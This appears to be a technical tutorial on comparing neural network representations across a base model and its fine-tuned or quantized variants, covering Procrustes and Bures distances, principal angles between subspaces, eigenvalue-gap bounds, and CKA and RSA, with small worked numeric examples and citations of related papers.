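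The proof for the unsquared distance is short. Let Q₁ be the best map of W onto X and Q₂ the best map of Y onto W. Their product is one possible map of Y onto X, so the best map does at least as well, and

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YQ₂Q₁‖ ≤ ‖X − WQ₁‖ + ‖WQ₁ − YQ₂Q₁‖.

The last term equals ‖W − YQ₂‖ because applying Q₁ to both matrices doesn't change lengths. The right-hand side is therefore d(X, W) + d(W, Y). The argument fails for maps that stretch, because they would change the last term.

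One minus the similarity isn't a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose a later checkpoint W stretches the original square by a factor of 7 along the first axis. Its similarity to Y is again 0.949, and its similarity to X is 0.8. One minus the similarity is therefore 0.051 from X to Y and from Y to W, but 0.2 from X to W, almost twice the sum of the two steps. The angles are 18.4 degrees for each step and 36.9 degrees from X to W, which is the sum of the steps up to rounding.

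The discrepancy grows with the number of steps. Suppose a team compares each of ten releases with the one before it, and each has turned 2 degrees further in the same direction. One minus similarity is 0.0006 at every step and 0.006 in total, but it is 0.060 between the original and the last release, ten times as much. The angles add up to 20 degrees, which is also the angle between the original and the last release. If the steps went in different directions, that angle would be less than the sum, so comparing the two shows whether the drift keeps going in one direction. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) relies on the same property to treat a network as a path through a space of shapes, but it first removes all linear stretching, which would make X and Y identical.

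Williams and colleagues counted violations of the triangle inequality in real data. Using one minus Procrustes similarity, they found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs of brain regions from recordings in mice, and in 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image classifiers compared at their first layer. They had expected more violations among networks that are close together, where one minus similarity departs most from the angle. Checkpoints from one training run are an extreme case of closeness. Many clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality. For the brain regions, switching from one minus similarity to the angle changed the hierarchical clustering, and the two trees were about 85% similar.

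The similarity, one minus the similarity and the angle all rank variants in the same order of closeness to a base model, so any of them will do for finding the closest variant. The choice matters when someone adds distances, averages them or feeds them to a clustering algorithm. Since taking the arccosine takes almost no computation, there is little reason to store anything other than the angle and the two norms.

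People often plot many models as points in two dimensions, but using a true metric doesn't make the plot accurate. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions reproduced the distances among their networks well, while two dimensions distorted them badly.

### The same distance from kernel matrices

Procrustes distance has a second definition that involves no rotation. The kernel matrix K = XXᵀ is an n by n table of inner products between inputs, and rotating X leaves it unchanged. The Bures distance, which comes from quantum physics, compares two such tables directly. Its square is

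tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2 tr((K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½),

where the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root. Harvey and colleagues show that this equals the squared Procrustes distance. The first two terms are ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖². The last trace adds up the square roots of the eigenvalues of K_X K_Y, which is XXᵀYYᵀ. Apart from zeros, the product XᵀYYᵀX has the same eigenvalues, and these are the squares of the singular values of XᵀY. Taking square roots and adding gives the nuclear norm. For the square, the nonzero eigenvalues of K_X K_Y are 16 and 4, whose square roots add up to 6, as before.

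The closed form is a metric even for layers of unequal width, because the Bures distance is a metric whatever the layers' widths. The two definitions always agree, so one can either rotate and subtract the representations or compare the pairwise relations between inputs, whichever is more convenient. When there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the kernel matrices are smaller and take less computation. CKA starts from the same two kernel matrices but compares them differently, and its scores can differ from Procrustes similarity by a factor of two or three.

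### Splitting the residual into scale and shape

A single distance doesn't show whether the variant's vectors grew or rearranged themselves. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, separate the two exactly. Let r_X = ‖X‖/√n, which is the root-mean-square length of the base model's vectors, and define r_Y in the same way. For any orthogonal map Q, let s_Q = tr(XᵀYQ)/(‖X‖‖Y‖) be the similarity under that map. Dividing the expanded square by n gives

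‖X − YQ‖²/n = r_X² + r_Y² − 2 r_X r_Y s_Q.

Subtracting 2r_X r_Y and adding it back completes a square:

‖X − YQ‖²/n = (r_X − r_Y)² + 2 r_X r_Y (1 − s_Q).

The first term is the scale part and the second is the shape part. For the square, r_X = 1 and r_Y = √2.5 ≈ 1.581. With the best map, the scale part is 0.581² = 0.338 and the shape part is 2 × 1.581 × 0.0513 = 0.162. They sum to 0.5, which is the squared distance, 2, divided by the number of inputs, 4.

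The identity doesn't require the best map, so it also applies with no rotation. In the example, the unrotated similarity is 0. The scale part stays at 0.338 and the shape part rises from 0.162 to 3.162, for a total of 3.5, or 14 divided by 4. The increase of exactly 3 is the part of the distance that the best rotation removes. An engineer can therefore report three numbers for each variant, which in this example are 0.338 for size, 0.162 for rearrangement and 3 for rotation.

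The names "scale" and "shape" can mislead. Stretching one axis raises the average length, so two-thirds of the fitted residual falls in the scale part even though the variant never scaled its vectors uniformly. A scale part above zero therefore does not prove that dividing by a constant would repair anything. The shape part also contains the factor r_X r_Y, so doubling the length of every variant vector doubles it even though the arrangement is the same. The factor 1 − s_Q does not change with length, so it is safer for comparing variants of different sizes. Lin and Sun apply the identity to uncentered vectors, where the average vector contributes to both parts, and use it to bound the model's loss.

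### When to fit a map

As the first section showed, a rotation can break a frozen probe but not one trained afresh. The unrotated comparison is therefore appropriate for anything that still uses the old coordinates, including a stored search index and the model's output layer. In the example, the unrotated similarity is 0, so the fitted value of 0.949 would be misleadingly high for these uses. The fitted value is appropriate if the team will retrain the probe or apply the fitted map to new vectors before using them, and for comparing variants trained from different random seeds.

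Lin and Sun use the unrotated comparison by default for quantized and fine-tuned variants because these inherit their base model's coordinates. The unrotated similarity also needs no decomposition and is easy to differentiate, so it can serve as a penalty during training. Applying a fitted rotation would also make two identical output layers look different, because it rotates only one of them. Lin and Sun found that the rotated and unrotated comparisons ranked variants about equally well, which suggests that most of their variants had rotated very little.

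Computing both values therefore seems best for any variant derived from its base. If they agree, there was little rotation to remove. If the fitted similarity is much higher, the coordinates changed but the relations between inputs were preserved.

*Procrustes-based distances for exploring between-matrices similarity* (2023) treats the amount of rotation as a separate distance, alongside the residual. It maps every matrix to a common reference and compares the maps. With X as the reference, the maps for X and Y are the identity and a 90-degree rotation, and the Frobenius distance between them is 2. This distance is reliable only if the data determine the whole map. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, XᵀY has rank at most 999 after centering, so at least 3,097 singular values are zero. How Q acts on the corresponding directions doesn't affect the residual, and the software sets it arbitrarily,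 so much of the measured rotation may come from the algorithm rather than the data.

### Fitting on some inputs and testing on others

As the previous section showed, a map in many dimensions can fit chance patterns, so judging the map by the inputs used to fit it is risky. A better test is to fit Q on one part of the inputs and measure the residual on the rest.

*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) uses this method to test whether a language model's vector for a word such as "limit" has the same geometry as the sum of its vectors for the pieces "li" and "mit". The researchers fitted an orthogonal map from the sums to the whole-word vectors on 2,745 words, applied it to 687 other words, and checked how often the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. Of the six models tested, Aya-expanse and Gemma 2 kept a high score through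 their later layers, while the two Llama models reached only a moderate score at the first layer, and it fell almost immediately afterward.

Without the held-out words, they could easily have missed this difference. The Llama models have 4,096 dimensions, more than the number of training words. By the formula for unrelated matrices, 2,745 rows of pure noise would reach a similarity of about 0.83 after fitting, so nearly every training word would match its partner even if the model had no such structure.

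A low held-out score is less conclusive than a high one because new inputs may extend along directions that the training inputs left undetermined, where the map is arbitrary. For a variant derived from its base, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to XᵀY before the decomposition can help. This is equivalent to penalizing the distance between Q and the identity, so the undetermined directions stay approximately where they were. Collecting more inputs than dimensions is the more general solution.

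Both the training and test inputs should be centered using the training averages, or else part of the fitting is done on the test inputs. If the rows are tokens, all of a document's tokens should go in the same half. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results uses all the data.

### Which inputs appear to have moved

After fitting a map, the total residual is reliable, but the residuals of individual rows often don't show which inputs moved most. Suppose fine-tuning moves only A, from (1, 0) to (1, 3), and leaves B, C and D in place. The product XᵀY has rows (2, 3) and (0, 2), and the best map rotates the variant by 36.9 degrees to bring A closer. This reduces the squared distance from 9 to 7, but A now appears to have moved by 2.41 instead of 3, and B, C and D each appear to have moved by 0.63. Centering first makes this worse, reducing A's apparent movement to 1.66 and increasing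 D's to 1.12.

A least-squares Procrustes fit can spread a large change in one point across points that did not change, which biologists call the Pinocchio effect. In *Dysmorphometrics*, Claes, Daniels and colleagues (2012) lengthened the nose of a model face by 30 millimeters and superimposed the new face on the old by least squares. The fit shifted the rest of the face, so unchanged landmarks also showed differences. *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics* concludes that positions after a Procrustes fit can't show which landmark is responsible for a difference. This happens because squared error gives each input influence in proportion to how far it has moved.

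One response is to fit the map only on anchors, which are inputs we have reason to believe did not change, and then apply it to all the embeddings. If we use B, C and D as anchors to compute both the averages and the map, A moves by 3 and the others by 0. It is hard to know which inputs to use as anchors.

Wang (2025), in *AETAS*, used a study of legal language to test how much the choice of words for fitting the rotation matters. The data were proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Wang trained separate word embeddings for each period, usually a decade, rotated them onto those of the 1900s using the whole shared vocabulary, and measured each word's movement as one minus the cosine. "Justice" moved most, by 0.57 between the 1750s and the 1850s, as its use shifted from an ideal to a judge's title. Wang then refitted the rotation using only the 1,000 words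 that had moved least. The rankings of words by movement under the two rotations had a rank correlation of 0.83.

This is fairly good agreement, but the evidence is thin. It consists of 19 measurements, from seven words over three overlapping spans of time, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether the amounts of movement changed. The choice of reference period mattered less. Using the 1850s instead of the 1900s gave a correlation of 0.97, and using the 1880s gave 0.95.

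The selection is also circular, as Wang acknowledges, because the stable words were identified using a first alignment on all words. If that first rotation absorbed a change that many words shared, those words would look stable, become anchors and lead to the same rotation again. Wang therefore treats the result as a robustness check and uses the full vocabulary for the main analysis. The procedure works in the four-point example because only one of the four inputs moved, so B, C and D have the smallest residuals even after the distorted fit.

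The engineer usually knows what data a model was fine-tuned on, and can avoid the circularity by choosing anchors from text on unrelated subjects before computing any distances. The map still needs many anchors, because one fitted on a few hundred in thousands of dimensions is mostly arbitrary.

A robust fit can find good anchors when nothing suggests them in advance. Claes and colleagues replace the squared error with functions that level off, so an input's influence first rises with its residual and then falls toward zero. Their own method estimates whether each landmark is an outlier, reduces its weight accordingly, refits and repeats. On the lengthened nose, the robust fit aligned the rest of the face perfectly. Like fitting on anchors, these methods assume that most of the inputs did not move.

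Comparing pairwise distances provides a check without alignment. In the example, the distances among B, C and D are the same in both models, and every distance that changed involves A. Wang ran a similar test, comparing each word's similarities to 1,000 fixed words in the two periods, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.72 with the ranking from alignment. An input that stands out under both methods has probably moved, but one that stands out only after alignment may be an artifact of the alignment map.

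## Comparing low-rank subspaces

A subspace comparison compares only the directions along which the vectors vary most, not the individual inputs. Some tools depend on those directions staying the same. For example, a search service may compress its index by storing only each document's coordinates along the base model's top 256 directions.

### Principal angles

1. Center each activation matrix by its own average and compute its singular value decomposition, X = U S Vᵀ.
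2. Keep the first k columns of V as a d by k matrix V_k, and do the same with Y to get W_k. The columns of each matrix have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span that model's principal subspace.
3. Multiply the two bases to get the k by k matrix V_kᵀW_k, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_k, which all lie between 0 and 1.
4. The principal angles are θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Choosing a different orthonormal basis for either subspace doesn't change the singular values, so the angles don't depend on which basis vectors the software returns.

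For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions contains axes 1 and 2, and another contains axis 1 and the direction (0, cos 30°, sin 30°). The product of the two bases has 1 and 0.866 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees.

People usually reduce the angles to one number:

- The sine of the largest angle measures the direction that has turned furthest.
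- The chordal distance is the square root of the sum of the squared sines.
- The Grassmann distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, in radians. It is the length of the shortest path that turns one subspace into the other.
- Subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines.

The table gives each value for the two planes and for two invented variants with k = 16. In one variant, a single direction has turned by 90 degrees and the remaining 15 have not moved. In the other variant, all 16 principal angles are 14.5 degrees.

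| Summary | Two planes | One direction turned 90° | All 16 turned 14.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine of the largest angle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chordal distance | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Grassmann distance | 0.524 | 1.571 | 1.011 |
| Subspace overlap | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Overlap and chordal distance can't distinguish the two variants, although a probe that reads the one lost direction would fail on the first and probably still work on the second. The two measures always agree because each can be computed from the other. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) gives the chordal distance as the square root of k minus the sum of the squared cosines, which equals √(k(1 − overlap)). It seems worth reporting the largest angle alongside the overlap, or plotting all k angles.

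Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list eight distances and note that any distance that depends only on the relative position of two subspaces must be a function of the principal angles. One of the eight is confusingly called "Procrustes". It is the smallest Frobenius distance between orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, 0.518 for the two planes, and does not use activation matrices. Ye and Lim leave out the sine of the smallest principal angle because it can be zero for different subspaces, as it is for these planes.

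Two models' subspaces can differ in dimension when each model keeps as many directions as it has singular values above some threshold. The simplest way to extend a distance to this case is to use only as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions, so a line inside a plane is at distance zero from it. This is useful for checking whether a variant has kept all of its base model's directions, but it doesn't detect directions the variant has added, and it isn't a metric.

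### The overlap of unrelated subspaces

Two unrelated subspaces still overlap a little. To find out how much, fix one k-dimensional subspace and draw the other at random. Each column of the random basis is a random unit vector, whose d squared coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry each squared coordinate averages 1/d, whichever perpendicular axes we use. If we choose the axes so that the first k span the fixed subspace, the share of the vector's squared length inside that subspace averages k/d. Overlap is the average of this share over the k columns, so

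expected overlap of unrelated subspaces = k/d.

With k = 16 and d = 4,096 this is 0.004, and the typical deviation is about √2/d, or 0.0003.

The chance level depends on how overlap is defined. Some researchers average the cosines without squaring them, which gives a chance level of about 0.85√(k/d), or 0.053, by the quarter-circle law used earlier for the similarity of unrelated matrices. Others take the square root of the average squared cosine, which gives √(k/d), or 0.0625. A reported value of 0.06 is therefore close to chance under either of these definitions, but about fifteen times the chance level if overlap is the average squared cosine.

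In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the plain average of the cosines to compare subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096-dimensional vectors. The four tasks were adding two numbers and finding the month, weekday or hour that comes some steps after a given one. For each task, they trained a subspace so that copying a vector's component in it from one prompt to another changed the answer as expected. Around layers 16 to 20, the subspaces that held the answers to different tasks were far more alike than 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces.

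Random pairs from the whole space are an easy baseline to beat here, because training started each basis inside the principal components that held at least 90% of the variance, and the tasks may share many of those components. If they shared 100, two random 16-dimensional subspaces within those 100 directions would overlap by 0.16 on average, about forty times k/d. The paper's other evidence is harder to dismiss. When Feucht and colleagues copied components from an addition prompt such as "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered with the month corresponding to the sum (February, in this case).

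For a variant derived from its base, the chance level k/d is only a lower reference point, because the overlap starts at 1 and rarely falls close to chance. We also need an upper reference point, which we can get by splitting the inputs into two halves and computing the base model's principal subspace on each. The overlap between these two subspaces will be below 1 even though the model is the same, and we can't detect drift that lowers the overlap by less than that gap.

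### Choosing k

Sometimes the application determines k. If a search index stores 256 principal components, those 256 directions are the ones to compare. Otherwise, a common rule is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. This can give a different k for each model, and a single direction with very high variance can reach the threshold alone, leaving k = 1. Another option is to increase k for as long as the two halves of the base model's inputs give nearly the same subspace.

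Comparing top-k subspaces at any single k can give a misleading result. Suppose a four-dimensional layer has variances 10, 5, 4.9 and 1 along its axes, and fine-tuning changes them to 10, 4.9, 5 and 1.

| k | Base model's axes | Variant's axes | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Almost nothing has changed, but at k = 2 alone the subspaces look no more alike than two random planes. A plot of overlap against k, with k/d drawn underneath, shows a dip at that one value and full agreement on either side. If a direction has really been lost, the overlap falls at some k and recovers only slowly as k grows.

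Alongside the curve, it is useful to compare how much of the variant's variance the base model's top k directions capture with how much the variant's own top k capture. At k = 2 the shares are 71.3% and 71.8%, so the base model's directions capture almost as much as the variant's own. Captured variance weights each direction by its variance, whereas overlap gives a direction with half the variance the same weight as one with a thousandth of it.

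The curve is uninformative at large k. Once k exceeds d/2, two subspaces must share at least 2k − d dimensions. With k = 3,072 and d = 4,096, the overlap can't fall below 0.67, and unrelated subspaces score 0.75.

The search for the best subspace size can also stop too early. Feucht and colleagues trained subspaces of every size from 1 to 8 dimensions, and went up to 16 for hours and addition, where the smaller sizes hadn't reached 90% accuracy. The best size was usually the largest they tried. For the first number in an addition, a 16-dimensional subspace gave the expected answer only 62% of the time, so the information may not fit in a subspace that small, or may not be cleanly separable at that point in the network.

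Some measures don't require choosing k. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) combines the participation ratio of each representation with a measure called the effective number of shared dimensions. If fine-tuning compresses a representation but uses only directions it already had, the participation ratio should fall, and the number of shared dimensions should be about equal to the new ratio. Single-number measures like these are convenient for comparing many models, but they don't show where in the spectrum a change occurred.

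### Small gaps between eigenvalues

The dip at k = 2 reflects a general problem with close eigenvalues. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. When two eigenvalues are close, the cloud of vectors is almost circular in the plane of the two directions, so a tiny change can turn its longest axis a long way.

Suppose two coordinates have variances 1.00 and 0.99 and are uncorrelated in the base model. Fine-tuning correlates them slightly, which puts 0.005 in both off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. For a symmetric matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it, the leading direction turns by an angle φ given by

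tan 2φ = 2b/(a − c).

Here tan 2φ = 0.01/0.01 = 1, so 2φ is 45 degrees and the leading direction turns by 22.5 degrees. The variances along the new principal directions are 1.002 and 0.988, hardly different from before. If the second variance had been 0.50 instead of 0.99, the same change would have turned the leading direction by only 0.6 degrees.

The plane that contains both directions doesn't move in either case. The stability of a k-dimensional subspace therefore depends on the gap between eigenvalues k and k + 1, not on the gaps among the first k. Comparing principal directions one at a time, the first with the first and the second with the second, is vulnerable to every small gap. If two eigenvalues are equal, their individual eigenvectors are arbitrary, which is why, as *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* explains, the classical theorem on this problem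 concerns subspaces.

That theorem, which Davis and Kahan published in 1970, limits how far a subspace can turn. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a convenient modern form. If Σ_X and Σ_Y are the two covariance matrices, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of Σ_X, and θ_k is the largest principal angle between the top-k subspaces, then

sin θ_k ≤ 2‖Σ_Y − Σ_X‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1}).

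The norm here is the operator norm, which for a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the example the norm is 0.005 and the gap is 0.01, so the bound on the sine is 1, which is uninformative because no sine exceeds 1. With a second variance of 0.50, the bound is 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 1.1 degrees, twice the true angle.

This form comes from *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014). The original theorem has no factor of 2 but measures the gap between an eigenvalue of one matrix and an eigenvalue of the other. This is awkward for statisticians, who usually want to assume something about the true covariance matrix without also having to control the eigenvalues of a random sample. An engineer comparing two models can compute both sets of eigenvalues, and so can use the original theorem. In the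 example, the original bound is 0.005/(1.00 − 0.988), or 0.41, which limits the turn to 24.5 degrees, compared with a true turn of 22.5 degrees.

Yu and colleagues construct an example in which a change barely larger than half the eigenvalue gap makes the new principal subspace perpendicular to the old one. The base matrix has some eigenvalues equal to 3 and the rest equal to 1, a gap of 2. The change lowers the large eigenvalues to just under 2 and raises the small ones to 2, so the directions that had the smallest eigenvalues now have the largest.

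They also prove a version that starts from the activation matrices instead of their covariances. With σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … now the singular values of X, it gives

chordal distance ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖Y − X‖) √k ‖Y − X‖ / (σ_k² − σ_{k+1}²).

A small unrotated difference between the two models therefore guarantees nearby subspaces only if the gap is wide compared with σ₁. For example, with k = 4, σ₁ = 10 and a gap of 1 in the squared singular values, a difference of 0.01, a thousandth of σ₁, allows a chordal distance of up to 0.8 out of a possible 2. The guarantee is weak for layers with one dominant direction, because their σ₁ is large compared with the gap.

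Sampling error also changes the covariance matrix, so a subspace with a small eigenvalue gap at its boundary moves even when the same model is given a new sample of inputs. If the eigenvalues drop clearly at some point, it makes sense to set k there, but often they decline smoothly. A large angle at one k is then weak evidence of drift. The share of captured variance is a safer measure, because directions with nearly equal variances can replace one another in the subspace without changing it much.

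### Subspaces of activations, inputs and weights

Researchers apply principal angles to three different objects, and the results mean different things.

| Subspace | Where it lies | What the two models must share | Chance level of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k columns of V (activation space) | d dimensions | Coordinates | k/d |
| Top k columns of U (over the inputs) | n dimensions | Inputs, in the same order | k/(n − 1) after centering |
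| Main directions of a weight matrix or its update | d dimensions, for a layer's output | Coordinates | k/d |

The columns of V are directions in activation space, so comparing them makes sense only if the coordinates have the same meaning in both models. This assumption is reasonable for a fine-tuned or quantized variant but fails for a model trained from another seed. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) measured both cases with BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional vectors. They trained probes for nine tasks, such as labeling parts of speech, and compared the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights. The subspaces differed by about 60 degrees when the models started from the same weights but saw slightly different data, and by more than 80 degrees when the models started from different seeds.

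Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that starting conditions affect representation learning more than small differences in data do, but the angles alone don't establish this. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average cosine of about 0.14, or 82 degrees. An angle above 80 degrees is therefore close to chance, and two networks that had learned identical representations up to a rotation could also produce it. The 60-degree result is more informative because it is well below chance, which shows that a shared start keeps the coordinates partly aligned.

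Each column of U has one number per input, which gives that input's position along one principal direction. If Q is an orthogonal map, then XQ = U S (VᵀQ), so rotating the activations changes V but not U. Comparing the top k columns of U from two models therefore requires matching inputs but not shared coordinates, and the layers can have different widths.

The cosines of these angles are the canonical correlations of the two sets of columns. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the base model's dimensions and a weighted sum of the variant's dimensions that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then repeats this for pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones until no dimensions remain. Applied to the full matrices, CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map, so it is useless once d reaches n, as Kornblith and colleagues pointed out.

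SVCCA (singular vector CCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, discards the low-variance directions of each matrix and then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced matrices. These correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets of U columns. The truncation helps only if k, the number of directions kept, is much smaller than n, the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 500 directions, two unrelated models have an average squared correlation of 0.5. SVCCA also weights all the directions it keeps equally, whereas a later variant, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to the correlated directions that account for more of the original representation.

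SVCCA requires matching inputs, so it is unsuitable for some purposes. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues wanted to compare tasks whose datasets contain different sentences, and cited this requirement as a reason for using the angles between probe subspaces instead.

Weight subspaces can be compared without running any inputs through the model. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune one base model separately on six small tasks, such as counting the letters in a list or counting the numbers in a list. It compared the column subspaces of the weight corrections, which are the directions in which a correction can push the layer's output. Its score is the square root of subspace overlap, so the two planes at 30 degrees would score 0.935 instead of 0.875. Tasks that looked alike to a human reader, such as the two counting tasks,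 had relatively high scores.

Two weight corrections can overlap for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Magakyan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that in a LoRA correction BA, the matrix A stays close to its random starting value. If every task starts from the same A, the row subspaces look alike regardless of task, so they compared only the column subspaces. A weight subspace also doesn't determine how far the activations move. The correction acts only on the part of an input that lies in the row space of A, so if the inputs in use have almost no component there, the activations barely change, however far the weight subspace is from any other.

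### What each measure misses

Shuffling the rows of an activation matrix gives every input some other input's vector. This ruins a search index but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so every principal angle in activation space is zero. The same can happen when only two inputs trade places. Suppose the base model puts A, B, C and D at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and the variant exchanges B and C. Both sets of points span the plane of the first two axes, so their subspace overlap at k = 2 is 1. However, B's distance from A rises from 1.41 to 2, and C's falls from 2 to 1.41. Procrustes similarity is 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, because no rotation can undo an exchange of neighboring corners.

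Procrustes distance has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss a change in a low-variance direction. Suppose a base model has 60% of its variance along axis 1, 39% along axis 2 and 1% along axis 3. The variant keeps each input's three values but moves the third from axis 3 to axis 4, where the base model's values were all zero. At k = 3, the subspace overlap is 0.67 and the largest angle is 90 degrees. A frozen probe that reads axis 3 receives zero for every input. The unrotated similarity is still 0.99, an angle of 8 degrees, which looks like mild drift. The rotated similarity is exactly 1, since a rotation can bring axis 4 back to axis 3.

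The table adds two more changes. In the first, the variant stretches the square formed by A, B, C and D by a factor of 2 along the first axis. In the second, it moves the square, without changing its shape, into a plane perpendicular to the original, which requires at least four dimensions. "Input overlap" is the average squared canonical correlation between the top k columns of U.

| Change | k | Activation overlap | Input overlap | Unrotated similarity | Procrustes similarity |
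|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs exchange places | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A direction with 1% of the variance turns 90° | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Stretch along one axis | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Whole cloud turns into a new plane | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the unrotated similarity is below 1 in every row, and in the second row it is so close to 1 that most people would ignore the difference. How much that row matters depends on what the low-variance direction encodes. Variance measures how far the vectors spread along a direction, so a direction that encodes a property few inputs have may have very little variance even if the model or a probe relies on it.

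Activation overlap also detects the turn only with the right k. At k = 2, the overlap in the second row would be 1 because the turned direction isn't among the top two. If the turned direction ranked 300th by variance, a comparison that stopped at k = 16 would miss it too. A team that knows which directions its probe uses can measure those directly instead of selecting directions by variance.

### Centroids on a PCA plot

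Papers on fine-tuning often use a simpler method. They project the activations of both models onto two principal components, plot the two sets of points, and measure the distance between their centers. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou, et al., 2026) calls this distance the PCA shift and calculates it at every layer, on a set of harmful prompts, to compare models fine-tuned with differently chosen safety examples.

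Centering removes the shift between centroids from both the Procrustes and subspace distances, so the distance between centroids is a separate measure. It depends only on that shift, so it is zero for every change in the table above, because every cloud there has its average at the origin.

The projection also depends on which data determined the two components. For example, a variant might shift all four points of the square, which lies in the plane of axes 1 and 2, by 5 along axis 3. If the components come from the base model's activations, they are axes 1 and 2, and the plotted centroids coincide. If they come from both models' activations together, the shift creates most of the variance, so axis 3 becomes the first component and the plotted centroids are 5 apart. If each model gets its own PCA and centering, both centroids are at the origin however the activations shifted.

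Projection can also only shorten a distance, and the amount varies by layer and variant if the components change. Measuring the distance between the two average vectors in all d dimensions avoids these problems and takes less work.

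## Choosing a measure and setting an alarm threshold

A Procrustes angle of 8 degrees between a base model and its fine-tuned variant may be large or small, depending on how far the vectors move when nothing important has changed. Common alternatives to Procrustes distance, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), would give different numbers for the same change, so a threshold that works for one measure can be useless for another.

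### CKA and RSA

Both measures compare tables of relations between inputs, so neither requires a fitted rotation. CKA uses inner products. For centered activation matrices X and Y, the tables are the kernel matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. An equivalent formula uses d by d matrices, which are smaller when there are more inputs than dimensions:

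CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where all the norms are Frobenius norms.

In the earlier example of the square, the variant stretches one axis by a factor of 2 and then rotates by 90 degrees. XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0), so the numerator of CKA is 16 + 4 = 20. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, so its norm is √8. YᵀY is diagonal with entries 2 and 8, so its norm is √68. CKA is therefore 20/√544, or 0.857, while Procrustes similarity is 0.949. Like Procrustes similarity, CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, so it can't detect a rotation that has broken a frozen probe.

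RSA computes the distance between every pair of the n inputs in each model, then correlates the two resulting lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances. Klabunde and colleagues call RSA a framework in their survey, because the user chooses both the distance and the type of correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed it in neuroscience in 2008, compared the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

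The result of RSA can depend on the choice of distance. In the base model's square, the four sides have Euclidean length 1.41 and both diagonals have length 2. In the variant, the sides have length 2.24 and the diagonals 4 and 2, so one diagonal is now the longest of the six distances and the other is the shortest. The rank correlation between the two models' Euclidean distances is exactly 0. With cosine distances, which depend only on angles, it is exactly 1, because the stretch didn't change the angle between any two corners as seen from the center. Six distances are too few for a serious analysis, but "RSA" is ambiguous unless the distance is named, just as "Procrustes similarity" is ambiguous without a formula.

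### Why large components dominate CKA

CKA and Procrustes similarity weight the principal directions differently. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, explain this with two models that have the same singular vectors and different singular values. If the values are a₁, a₂, … for the base model and b₁, b₂, … for the variant, then

Procrustes similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²),

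CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ⁴ · Σ bᵢ⁴).

The variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. Procrustes similarity therefore weights each direction in proportion to its variance, while CKA weights it in proportion to its variance squared. A direction with ten times the variance of another has a hundred times the weight in CKA.

The effect is easiest to see when the variant is a copy of the base model with some directions deleted. Procrustes similarity is then the square root of the share of variance that remains, and CKA is the square root of the share of the sum of squared variances that remains. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1 each. Deleting the hundred small directions removes half the variance, so Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, while CKA falls only to √(10,000/10,100), or 0.995. Deleting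 the large direction instead also removes half the variance, so Procrustes similarity is still 0.71, but CKA falls to 0.10.

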